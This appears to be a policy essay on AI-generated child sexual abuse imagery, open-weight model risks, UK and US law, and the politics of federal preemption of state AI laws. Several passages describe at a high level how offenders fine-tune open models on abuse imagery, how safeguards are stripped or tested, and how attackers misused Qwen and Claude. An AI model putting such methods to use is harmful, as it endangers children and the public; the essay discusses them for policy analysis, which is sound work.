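The most widely cited counts of AI-made abuse images come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove CSAM from the internet. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, Pandey (2026) reports the newest count, which is 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Analysts checked each image and counted those that met the legal definition of CSAM. The new figures cover only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian. The IWF used the figures to urge the European Union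 to act.

IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, including 3,443 videos, up from 13 videos in 2024. Desmarais (2026) writes in *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* that the material came from user reports.

The headline comparison makes the growth in still images look steadier than it was. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the 2025 total 14% above the 2024 total, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. The number of still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, while the number of videos rose sharply. Still images then rose sharply in 2026, when the total for six months almost matched that for all of 2024. This increase is large, but smaller than the comparison with 2025 suggests.

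All of these figures count only what analysts saw, so they would rise if the public reported more, even if offenders made nothing new. They may also be too low. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that analysts can no longer rely on the overly polished look that once identified AI images. Analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim from real photographs. The IWF also says AI-made material is still a comparatively small part of all the CSAM it deals with.

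In the first half of 2026, a service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down received 420 reports from children who believed someone had faked or altered the pictures, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA.

Indirect evidence suggests that a substantial share of the material came from open-weight models, though the IWF's counts don't show the share and it is seldom possible to tell from a finished picture which model made it. Offenders train off-the-shelf models further on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the results, according to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The IWF found one web page with links to altered models of 128 named victims. Altering a model this way normally requires its weights, because a company that offered the same service on its own servers could see what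 the customer uploaded.

Hosted models are also a source of abuse imagery. In January 2026 the IWF said it had found sexualised images of girls on a dark-web forum whose users claimed to have made them with Grok, which runs on xAI's servers. The charity also reports that a single application can now generate abuse imagery with hardly any effort from the user, who may not know which model it uses. Most custom-made generators probably use open-weight models, but nobody can quantify those models' share of the images.

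### The AI safety concern is about other models

AI safety groups worry most about the weights of far more capable models, which might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. O'Brien and colleagues collect warnings from three leading companies in 2025. Google wrote that within a few months, revised versions of Gemini could give novices dangerous help. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

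All three companies kept the weights of these models private. But O'Brien and colleagues cite research showing that open-weight models are only six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that gap held, models of similar ability became available to download during 2026.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous a bad actor could make them. Its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company already rated below its "high" level of danger, and was at most slightly better at biology than open models that were already available. This is reassuring, but only about that model at that time. The test also shows that developers can measure what a bad actor could turn a model into, as well as how it behaves at release.

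Attackers have used an open-weight model in at least one real, though modest, attack. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, to write commands for collecting documents from infected machines. A competent programmer could have written the commands by hand. The attackers used a copy of Qwen on Hugging Face's servers, so someone could have cut off their access. Anthropic found the extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025 because the criminals were using Claude through Anthropic's systems. If they had run an equally capable model on their own hardware, no company would have had a record of it. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, warned that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

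The two concerns rest on different kinds of evidence. The IWF counts crimes that have happened, while the case about biology depends on what models can do in tests and how bad a single successful misuse would be. A parent might fairly ask why the hypothetical harm gets the attention, and an AI safety group might fairly answer that nobody can withdraw the weights after the first disaster.

The model that most concerns one camp can be of no concern to the other. Stable Diffusion can't explain how to grow a virus, and its training took only a tiny fraction of the computation at which frontier laws begin to apply. A language model with detailed knowledge of virology may be unable to generate images. A ban on publishing the weights of models that pass some test of skill in biology or hacking would therefore leave nearly every tool that offenders use to make abuse images legal to publish. A company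 could also publish the most capable language model in the world under a law that banned only abuse-image generators.

The jump from 13 videos to 3,443 in a year suggests that offenders benefit quickly from newer generators, so it might have helped if developers had withheld the weights of good video models. But tests for biological weapons capabilities don't measure video quality, so a capability limit would keep those weights from being released only if it were written with children in mind.

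### Who defends openness, and why

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, argued in a July 2024 report that publishing model weights lets more people take part in research, weakens the hold of a few large companies on the market, and lets people use AI without sending their data to anyone else. It advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict weights for now.

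Nobody else can read a user's conversation with a downloaded model. This alarms child-protection groups, but it also protects privacy, because nobody can leak the conversation, subpoena it or report it to the police by mistake. A lawyer can work on a confidential memo, and a girl with an abusive father can ask for advice without leaving a transcript for him to find.

The argument that openness allows outside scrutiny has the best example behind it, since Thiel could search LAION-5B only because LAION had published its links. Outsiders can't search a closed company's data this way. Several leading developers have said they filter harmful content out of their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues note that none gives precise details of what it removed, how, or how well the filtering worked. These researchers work mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, and the UK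 AI Security Institute, a government body. They published their own models so that others could study them, but withheld the text they had filtered out. Many AI safety researchers depend on open weights for such studies, which is one reason AI safety advocates are divided over open models.

In 2024, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI argued against SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, because they feared it would damage open development. Encode co-sponsored the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it.

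Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who defend open models, argued in 2024 that critics should measure how much these models add to what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. They found that the evidence of added risk was thin for biological weapons but better for sexual images made without consent, including images of children. This concession is awkward for AI safety groups, which say least about the harm from open weights that is best documented by this standard.

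### Cleaning the training data

Developers have the most control over a model before they release it, starting with its training data. Thorn, an American charity that builds tools against child sexual abuse, published "safety by design" principles for generative AI in April 2024 with the non-profit All Tech Is Human. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI were among the companies that committed to them. Thorn asks developers to detect, remove and report CSAM in their training data. It also asks them to keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content when they train image generators, so that a model is less likely to learn to combine them.

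Removing known CSAM from training data takes few resources, and no camp objects to it. It is still necessary. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that in 2025 Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of items of suspected CSAM in material it had gathered for AI training.

*Deep Ignorance* is the most careful public test of whether filtering training data protects a model even after someone alters it, though it concerns biology, not images. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from ordinary text. For others, the researchers first removed biology documents that might bear on weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective filter passed those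 documents to a classifier, which decided which to keep. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

On the harder of two tests, the filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no decline in the models' knowledge of other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of this kind of further training. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best existing methods.

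O'Brien and colleagues report that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool, and that none of the defences they tried held against the strongest combination of attacks. They also acknowledge that their models were small and that their test questions were a fairly harmless substitute for real knowledge of weapons. In absolute terms, 10,000 training steps is not many, because anyone able to run a hundred can probably run thousands.

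O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the shortage of suitable training data. The biology documents they used come from a larger collection that also covers hacking and chemistry and that cost over $200,000 to make, including its tests. They infer that good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, and they think that truly dangerous data may be much harder to assemble. Child-protection groups can rely less on such a shortage, because someone who wants to turn a filtered generator into an abuse generator needs abuse images, and many offenders already have them.

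Filtering may also be less effective for image models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in a small number of documents and fails for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text, which a model can learn from almost any data. An image generator can produce abuse material without learning any rare facts. Thorn's advice to separate children from adult sexual content is sensible, but a developer who follows it strictly has to exclude one of the two from the training data or train separate models. Stability AI removed most explicit images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 in late 2022, but many users disliked the result and stayed with version 1.5.

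### When testing a model is a crime

Thorn's principles also call for developers to test their models for abuse imagery before release. However, a tester who gets past the safeguards creates CSAM. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* describes this as the main legal difficulty in Britain, where a tester can commit an offence even by producing a criminal image inadvertently. In a memorandum to the UK Parliament, the government said that developers could not identify when their safeguards failed or verify that a fix had worked. Testing is easier in biology, because testers can ask about harmless topics that stand in for the dangerous ones, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

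American researchers have a similar problem because federal law has no general exemption for creating or possessing CSAM to test a model. They can test separately whether a model will produce adult sexual content and whether it will depict children, but they can only guess from those results whether it would combine the two.

In November 2025 the British Home Office minister Lord Hanson proposed a legal defence for approved testers, which would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). He presented it to the House of Lords later that month (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Ministers could designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as testers, according to the government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

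The scheme became law in the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. But the Act only gives the Secretary of State a power to permit testing, so developers gain no protection until ministers use it. Whoever drafts the regulations will also have to consider open-weight generators, because a realistic test of one would include what it can do after an offender has altered it. To find that out, the tester must build a generator of the kind the Act bans. The government's factsheet says that ministers may let organisations possess such generators to examine their capabilities, but it doesn't say whether organisations may also make them.

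### Britain's ban on models built for abuse

In England and Wales, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which plainly covers a file of weights. Sections 73 and 74 create the same offence in Northern Ireland and Scotland. People have a defence if they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the thing was.

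The ban depends on what someone made or adapted the model for, not on what it can do. The government says it will not criminalise AI developers. Stability AI would commit no offence by publishing a general image generator that others later misuse, but someone who trained it on abuse images would be committing one. The hard cases are in between, such as a hobbyist who publishes a generator with all its restrictions removed and advertises it as good for anything. A prosecutor would have to prove that the hobbyist adapted it for abuse images, or for "facilitating" their creation, and the hobbyist would say he meant it for adult pornography.

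The Act does not ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. In a Savanta poll that the IWF published in March 2026, 82% of British adults agreed that the government must ensure this.

The ban may not be in force yet. It did not take effect at Royal Assent, and the official text of the Act still marked it as prospective in late August 2026. Unless the Act says otherwise, its provisions start on dates that ministers set by regulation. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, describes the first group, which started on 29 June, and does not mention the abuse-image offence among them. In October, according to InternetUA, a government representative said that the authorities had banned such models. Either ministers had brought the offence into force by then, or the representative meant that Parliament had passed it. The Home Office's *Making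 or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), police guidance from the same month, covers separate offences for tools that fake nude pictures.

### Hosting sites, developers and users

Most people who want an altered model get it from a site where others share theirs. In 2025, Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute found about 35,000 downloadable models tuned to depict particular people, nearly all of them women. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times, mainly from Civitai, a site for sharing image models. The Tech Coalition also warns that offenders offer to build CSAM generators to order and sell them on online marketplaces.

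A few large sites are much easier to regulate than millions of users. The British offence exempts a hosting service that didn't know what a user had uploaded, as long as it removes the model promptly after finding out. The site therefore has no duty under this law to inspect uploads, and it might even prefer not to. Thorn asks hosts to go further by assessing models and refusing those built for abuse. Civitai signed up to Thorn's principles, but pressure from payment companies led it to ban models of real people in May 2025.

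Removing a model from a hosting site helps child-protection groups more than AI safety groups. If Civitai deletes a model that generates child abuse images after a week, casual users can no longer stumble on it there, although committed offenders will find it elsewhere. If a model that can help design a pathogen stays on Hugging Face for a week, the people who most wanted it will probably have downloaded it before it is deleted, so preventing that danger depends on the developer's decision before release.

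The IWF wants developers to bear more of the burden. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* calls for a legal requirement that AI products be safe by design, and its head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, said in October that companies must build tools that nobody could use for such abuse. No one who publishes an image generator's weights can guarantee that. A law that applied her words literally would ban open-weight image generators, which is much more than the British government has proposed. Developers could still publish weights under a duty to take reasonable precautions, such as cleaning the training data and testing altered versions of the model. AI safety groups could support a similar duty for biology, although they have not agreed on when a developer should keep weights private.

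Users are the least controversial target. British law already makes it a crime to create or possess AI-made CSAM. American law is less complete. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a possession charge against a man accused of making obscene images of children with Stable Diffusion, because the Supreme Court has protected the private possession of obscene material at home since 1969. The judge let the other charges stand, including one for producing the images, and prosecutors appealed. The ruling wouldn't protect someone whose images showed an identifiable child, which federal law treats as CSAM. But police have to find the user first, which is hard when someone generates images offline and never shares them.

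### Do chatbot age-check laws cover downloaded models?

Laws and bills that require age checks or set other rules for chatbots are mostly written for online services. Their wording covers a company that offers a companion app built on open weights as clearly as one that trained its own model, and most teenagers who use an open-weight model probably do so through such an app. It is unclear whether the rules cover the person who publishes the weights, the site that hosts them, or the person who runs the model at home.

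The GUARD Act, as introduced in the Senate in 2025, applied to anyone who "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" a chatbot to people in the United States, and it counted a "software application" as a chatbot. A model's weights alone are not an application, since they do nothing until a program loads them. But if a developer publishes weights together with a chat program, a court could well find that both the developer and the hosting site have made a chatbot available.

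It is then hard to see how either could obey the bill's rules on accounts, freezes and repeated checks. A publisher could check ages once, at the download, but could not freeze a copy on someone's laptop or stop the owner from passing it on. Limiting the 2026 text to companions helps less than it seems to, because a user can make many general models play a boyfriend by typing a paragraph of instructions. Read broadly, the bill would bar anyone from publishing a model with chat software unless the model reliably refused to play a companion, even after strangers had altered it. Nothing in the sponsors' public case for the bill suggests that they want this.

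California's SB 243 requires no age checks, but its duties to maintain a suicide protocol and give break reminders raise the same question of who must comply. They fall on an operator, anyone who makes a companion chatbot "platform" available to a user in the state. A downloadable model file is probably not a platform, but a hosting site that lets visitors chat with the model may well be an operator. Someone who runs a companion chatbot only for herself does not make it available to anyone else. Because the law sets no minimum size for operators, a father who set up a chatbot for his daughter on the family computer would arguably be one and have to maintain a suicide protocol, though prosecutors would be unlikely to enforce this.

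New York's S9051B covers only systems with a natural-language interface, which bare weights lack.

| | Publishing the weights | Hosting the file | Running the model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, 2025 text | Arguably covered if chat software comes with them | Arguably covered on the same condition | Not covered for private use |
| California SB 243 | Probably not covered | Probably covered only if visitors can chat on the site | Not covered for private use |
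| New York S9051B | Probably not covered without a chat interface | Probably covered only if visitors can chat on the site | Probably not covered for private use |
| UK abuse-image offence, once in force | Covered if someone made or adapted the model for abuse images | Exempt if the host didn't know and removes it promptly | Covered if the person knows or should suspect what it is |

The table includes the British offence for contrast. Its drafters wanted to cover files on private computers, so they included "information in electronic form" in the definition. American legislators could write a similar definition for chatbots, but they would then be regulating what people keep on their own computers, and civil-liberties groups would oppose that more strongly than any age check.

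For now, none of the three American measures covers a 15-year-old who installs a model on her own laptop. An app that runs models on her phone might receive the age signal that California will soon require, but a program she has compiled herself does not have to request one. Only whoever controls the laptop, usually her parents, can stop her.

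## Child-safety law in exchange for limits on state AI law

Most American laws on chatbots and frontier models are state laws, so Congress could undo much of what child-protection and AI safety groups have won with a single provision. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. The moratorium threatened both camps, and their campaign against it is still their biggest shared success. Later proposals have been a harder test of the alliance because they offer child-protection groups something in return for preemption of state laws.

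### The campaign against the moratorium

In their letter that May, Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance argued that Congress would wipe out state laws without replacing them with federal protections. They cited laws on sexualised AI companions, a concern of child-protection groups, and whistleblower protections, which AI safety groups want for employees of AI companies. Adam Billen of Encode said that technology companies already knew how to stall bills in Congress and now wanted to stop the states as well.

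The same four groups wrote again on 27 June, with more than 100 others. By then Senate Republicans had tied the moratorium to $500 million in broadband funding, so that it would bind states that took the money. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then offered a revision that cut the moratorium to five years and tried to exempt state laws on CSAM, children's online safety and people's rights to their own name, voice and likeness, according to a summary quoted in Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

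The exemption covered a child-safety law only if the law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. On 30 June more than 130 organisations objected that this condition made the exemption nearly worthless, because a law written to deal with AI companions burdens AI systems by design, and companies could challenge almost any such law in court. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risk from AI, and the digital-rights groups Access Now and Oakland Privacy. The Center for Arizona Policy, a conservative Christian group, signed alongside Greenpeace USA and the NAACP.

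Blackburn abandoned the deal that evening and approached the Democrat Maria Cantwell about an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025).

Child-protection groups had thus turned down an exemption for their own laws. This is weaker evidence of loyalty to their allies than it seems, because they argued that the exemption wouldn't work and didn't say whether they would accept an effective one.

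The coalition held together for another letter in the weeks after the vote. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation joined the leaders of the first campaign, and Access Now signed again. The signatories asked for audits, testing before and after release, whistleblower protection, stronger privacy law and products designed with children's well-being in mind. They did not ask for age checks, so Access Now, a digital-rights group, could sign without giving up its position. EFF, the ACLU and Fight for the Future did not sign this letter or either of the two from June.

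### The first attempt at a trade

Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November 2025, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Talk soon followed of pairing it with the House's version of KOSA, which lacked the duty of care. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project called that version "toxic and toothless" and accused House Republicans of using it to win a permanent ban on state AI laws. She wanted the House to pass the Senate's KOSA instead.

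Opponents of KOSA also rejected the trade. In Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2025), the group's lawyer Matt Lane complained that KOSA had "unnecessarily divided" critics of big technology companies, but said that his side and parents' groups broadly agreed in opposing preemption. On the right, The Daily Signal's *Don’t Let Big Tech Hold America’s Kids Hostage* urged Congress to take both subjects out of the annual defence bill and consider them separately. It cited a poll by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies that found voters opposed putting preemption in the defence bill by three to one. The institute itself opposes broad preemption, and few voters have probably thought much about what belongs in a defence bill.

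Congress passed that year's defence bill without preemption, and President Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws instead. The order made an exception for child safety, but the White House still opposed Utah's HB 286 two months later. Child-protection groups therefore had reason to read any promised exemption closely.

### How the scope of preemption decides who loses

A narrow preemption clause displaces a state law only where it conflicts with the federal one, while a broad clause displaces any state law on the same subject. Suppose federal law required a chatbot to remind minors every three hours that it isn't human, and a state required a reminder every hour. A company could obey both by giving hourly reminders, so the state rule would probably survive a narrow clause but not a broad one. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office drew this distinction between the two chambers' bills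 in *Blackburn Calls on Congress to Pass Senate Version of KOSA* (December 2025). The Senate's version would displace only state laws that "conflict" with it, while the House's would displace any state law that "relates to" it.

Congress can also override state law on some subjects and not others. If it blocked state rules on how companies develop models but not rules on how they offer chatbots to the public, California would keep its companion-chatbot law, SB 243, but lose its frontier AI law, SB 53. Child-protection groups would then have few state laws of their own to defend, and AI safety groups might have to oppose the bill almost alone.

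The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) comes close to this exchange. It advises Congress not to stop states from enforcing "generally applicable" laws that protect children, such as bans on CSAM, even when AI made the material. But it would forbid states to regulate AI development, on the grounds that development crosses state lines and affects national security. It proposes no binding duties on catastrophic risk to replace the state frontier laws. It recommends only that national-security agencies have the expertise to understand frontier models, consult their developers and plan for potential concerns.

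Child-protection groups would get less from this exemption than they might expect. A general ban on CSAM is clearly exempt, but a law aimed at companion chatbots may not count as generally applicable. The framework would also bar states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. A state could still prosecute someone who used an image generator to make abuse images, but it probably could not penalise the company that released the generator without safeguards.

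The framework is mixed for civil-liberties groups. It calls for age assurance on AI services that minors are likely to use, but an example it gives, a parent's statement of the child's age, is far less intrusive than a face scan. It also warns Congress against vague content standards and "open-ended liability", which is similar to EFF's complaint about KOSA.

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a draft in June 2026, separates the two kinds of state law most clearly. It would preempt state laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. It expressly exempts laws on the use or deployment of AI, general laws and ordinary injury claims. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy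 Roundup* (2026) interprets the preemption clause as covering the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan AI Bill Is Getting Preempted by Bipartisan Resistance* notes that states would keep their authority over companion chatbots.

In exchange, this draft would at least have given AI safety groups a requirement that large developers publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and submit to audits by federally licensed organisations, with fines of up to $1 million a day. California's law doesn't require audits. An AI safety group could reasonably prefer national audits to three years of state lawmaking, although Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

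The distinction between development and deployment can also work against child-protection groups. A state law requiring developers to remove CSAM from their training data would arguably regulate development, so the draft might block it.

| Proposal | State chatbot rules for children | State frontier laws | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years | None |
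| Cruz–Blackburn revision, June 2025 | Spared only if they put no undue burden on AI | Blocked for five years in states that took the money | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Uncertain, because only general laws are clearly safe | Blocked | Age assurance and safety features for minors, but no duties on catastrophic risk |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Spared | Blocked for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits |

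### The package that Blackburn negotiated

In June 2026 Axios reported that the White House was negotiating a different bargain with Blackburn, in which it would back her priorities in Congress in return for preemption of some state AI laws. Her office said the package would contain the Senate's version of KOSA, "age verification requirements", and the NO FAKES Act, which would let people sue over unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness.

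*White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that Blackburn's package would block state AI laws for three years. The Axios story it cites gives that period for the Obernolte–Trahan draft instead. Blackburn's office mentioned no time limit in its public description of the package.

The scope of the preemption was also unsettled. Blackburn's spokeswoman said the package would only stop states from legislating "on the same subject matter", according to Politico's *White House's new push to block state AI laws could ride on kids’ safety* (2026). That would probably leave SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in force, because neither KOSA nor NO FAKES deals with catastrophic risk. But the wording sounds much like the "relates to" clause that Blackburn had attacked six months earlier. If it meant what it seems to, child-protection groups would have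 gained a federal duty of care that states could not go beyond.

At a meeting on 8 June, White House officials described a broader proposal to the American Principles Project, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, RAINN and the conservative Ethics and Public Policy Center. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said the officials presented five points, one on KOSA, two on app stores and developers, and two on preemption. The preemption would have covered state versions of the GUARD Act and all state protections for children on social media, including age verification and parental consent.

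The package did not include the federal GUARD Act. On this account, the White House was asking child-protection groups to give up state rules on chatbots and children without a federal rule to replace them. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project told Politico that the groups had asked officials to add the GUARD Act or another chatbot regulation, and that the officials seemed receptive.

| Part of the package | Child-protection groups | AI safety groups | Civil-liberties groups |
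|---|---|---|---|
| Senate KOSA | Gain a duty of care | Little effect | Lose, if platforms remove lawful speech |
| NO FAKES Act | Gain some protection against fakes | Little effect on catastrophic risk | Lose, if platforms delete satire to be safe |
| App Store Accountability Act | Gain age checks and parental consent for downloads | Little effect | Lose, because every customer would need an age check |
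| Preemption on the same subjects | Lose stronger state laws | Frontier laws probably survive | Lose state protections they support on those subjects |
| Broader preemption of AI laws | Lose state chatbot laws | Lose state frontier laws | Lose state laws on privacy in AI |

Blackburn had offered AI safety groups more in March. Her own draft framework would have given AI developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It also included KOSA, with a clause that would let states go further to protect children, according to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*. Her office's summary of the June package didn't mention the duty of care or the clause on states.

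### What the groups did

Axios reported in *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* that child-protection groups were "uncomfortable with pre-empting state laws". Some were still open to bargaining. Schweppe, the most willing, said the White House understood that a robust child-safety package "is how you get to preemption". Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told Mitchell that his institute would accept preemption only if it was no broader than the federal protections in the same bill. An anonymous conservative advocate told Politico much the same, and worried that preemption would block state action that children might need later.

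Cochrane's condition would also help AI safety groups. If a bill can preempt state laws only on the issues its federal protections cover, a package about children can't block state laws on biological weapons. But the condition wouldn't stop a weak federal law on frontier AI from displacing stronger state ones.

Meta's decision in mid-June to drop its opposition to KOSA made people on both sides of the dispute more suspicious. It followed reports that the package would include preemption and the App Store Accountability Act, both of which Meta had lobbied for. Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026) cited this as proof that KOSA suits large technology companies, but an advocate who had worked on KOSA told Mitchell that a version Meta could accept was probably "a KOSA that I wouldn't want".

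Tech Oversight Project, which supports KOSA, warned in *Meta Wants to Co-Opt KOSA to Get Out of Court* (2026), citing Reuters, that Meta wanted language that would end thousands of lawsuits over addictive design. The group also complained that the White House was using KOSA as a "bargaining chip" and that negotiators had shut out parents who had lost children.

Two think tanks that dislike the patchwork of state AI laws also opposed the trade. ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI Deepfakes and Children's Safety* (2026) supported preemption but argued that pairing it with the other bills could undermine the debate on each. *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (Loesel, 2026), from the free-market James Madison Institute, objected that Americans would give up their privacy and free speech in exchange for preemption. Loesel pointed out that under the App Store Accountability Act a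 person would need an age check to download a weather or Bible app.

The published accounts name no AI safety group among those the White House consulted. These groups had the most to lose from a deal in which child-protection groups accepted KOSA and gave up the state frontier AI laws. In June it was reasonable to fear that this would split the two camps, but no split happened in public. No group in the published accounts agreed to such a deal, and Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies also signed the September 2026 letter asking for a federal floor that states could exceed.

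The proposed trade might have divided child-protection and AI safety advocates if the negotiators had produced a bill. They released no text during the June talks, some child-protection advocates withheld their endorsements until they could read a bill, and the White House said it had no position. Nobody had to choose between a finished KOSA and an ally's state AI laws. The visible disagreement was among child-protection advocates, some of whom were ready to negotiate over preemption while others wanted it kept out altogether.

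### From the summer to the new Congress

The bargain needed 60 votes in the Senate, so it needed support from Democrats. Trahan, who had put preemption in her own draft, told Politico that Blackburn's effort sounded partisan and had no chance. On the day the House passed the KIDS Act, Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) quoted Richard Blumenthal, KOSA's Democratic co-author, as saying preemption "should not be a part of it, period". Cantwell saw no need to tie child safety to "bad AI policy".

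President Trump met Blackburn and Cruz in the Oval Office on 20 July but did not endorse the package, according to Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. The House and Senate then had 33 shared working days left in the year. In August the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA and several chatbot bills as separate measures, so supporters could pursue KOSA without a deal with the White House.

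By September senators were talking about catastrophic risk instead. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was drafting an AI safety bill with Cruz and the Republican leader, John Thune. Sources told Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026) that it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. Cruz said it would address biological and nuclear threats. A day later, Gold reported (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026) that Cantwell had voiced concerns and that the negotiators disagreed over how far the bill should go.

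A federal frontier law would reverse the two camps' positions. AI safety groups would have a long-sought bill within reach, and child-protection groups would have to worry about what their allies might concede to get it. The draft was not public at the time, so outsiders couldn't check how it would affect state laws. The September letter suggests that AI safety groups were not then offering to trade away the states' powers.

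The annual defence bill again became a possible way to pass child-safety measures. In June Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin had proposed adding the STOP CSAM Act and a bill on sexually explicit deepfakes to it. As Axios described them, neither measure concerns state AI laws, so child-protection groups could pursue both without a bargain over preemption.

Democrats then won control of both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted Blackburn's package or any general preemption of state AI laws. Trump's executive order remained in place, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since that order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy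 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The elections make a Republican bargain like Blackburn's much less likely, but preemption is still possible. Some Democrats will consider it on the right terms, as Trahan's draft shows. Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* listed Chuck Schumer among those keen to pass a preemptive AI bill, and Senate Democrats re-elected him as their leader on 1 December. Companies may also want such a bill more than before. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress, now that Democrats have won six more governorships and full control of six more states.

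Democrats will also be four votes short of the 60 they need to pass most bills in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever they pass. If they want KOSA's duty of care to become law before he leaves office, they will probably need to offer Republicans something, and the White House has been asking for preemption.

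## Whether the alliance is worth its costs, and terms the camps could share

Child-protection and AI safety groups would both lose if Congress overrode state AI laws, so it makes sense for them to fight preemption together. It is harder to say whether AI safety groups should also help pass child-safety laws. Those laws take up legislators' time, and some of them require age checks, which many privacy groups oppose.

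### What AI safety groups might gain

Transformer's late-2025 article *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* argues that popular rules for children could prepare the way for rules on catastrophic harm. Its best example is AB 1064, a California chatbot bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in October 2025. Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer at Common Sense Media, told Transformer that the original version would have required developers to put their products through a safety audit, which he compared to testing a child's car seat before anyone can use it. He thinks that requiring companies to look for any harm their products do would also benefit people other than children.

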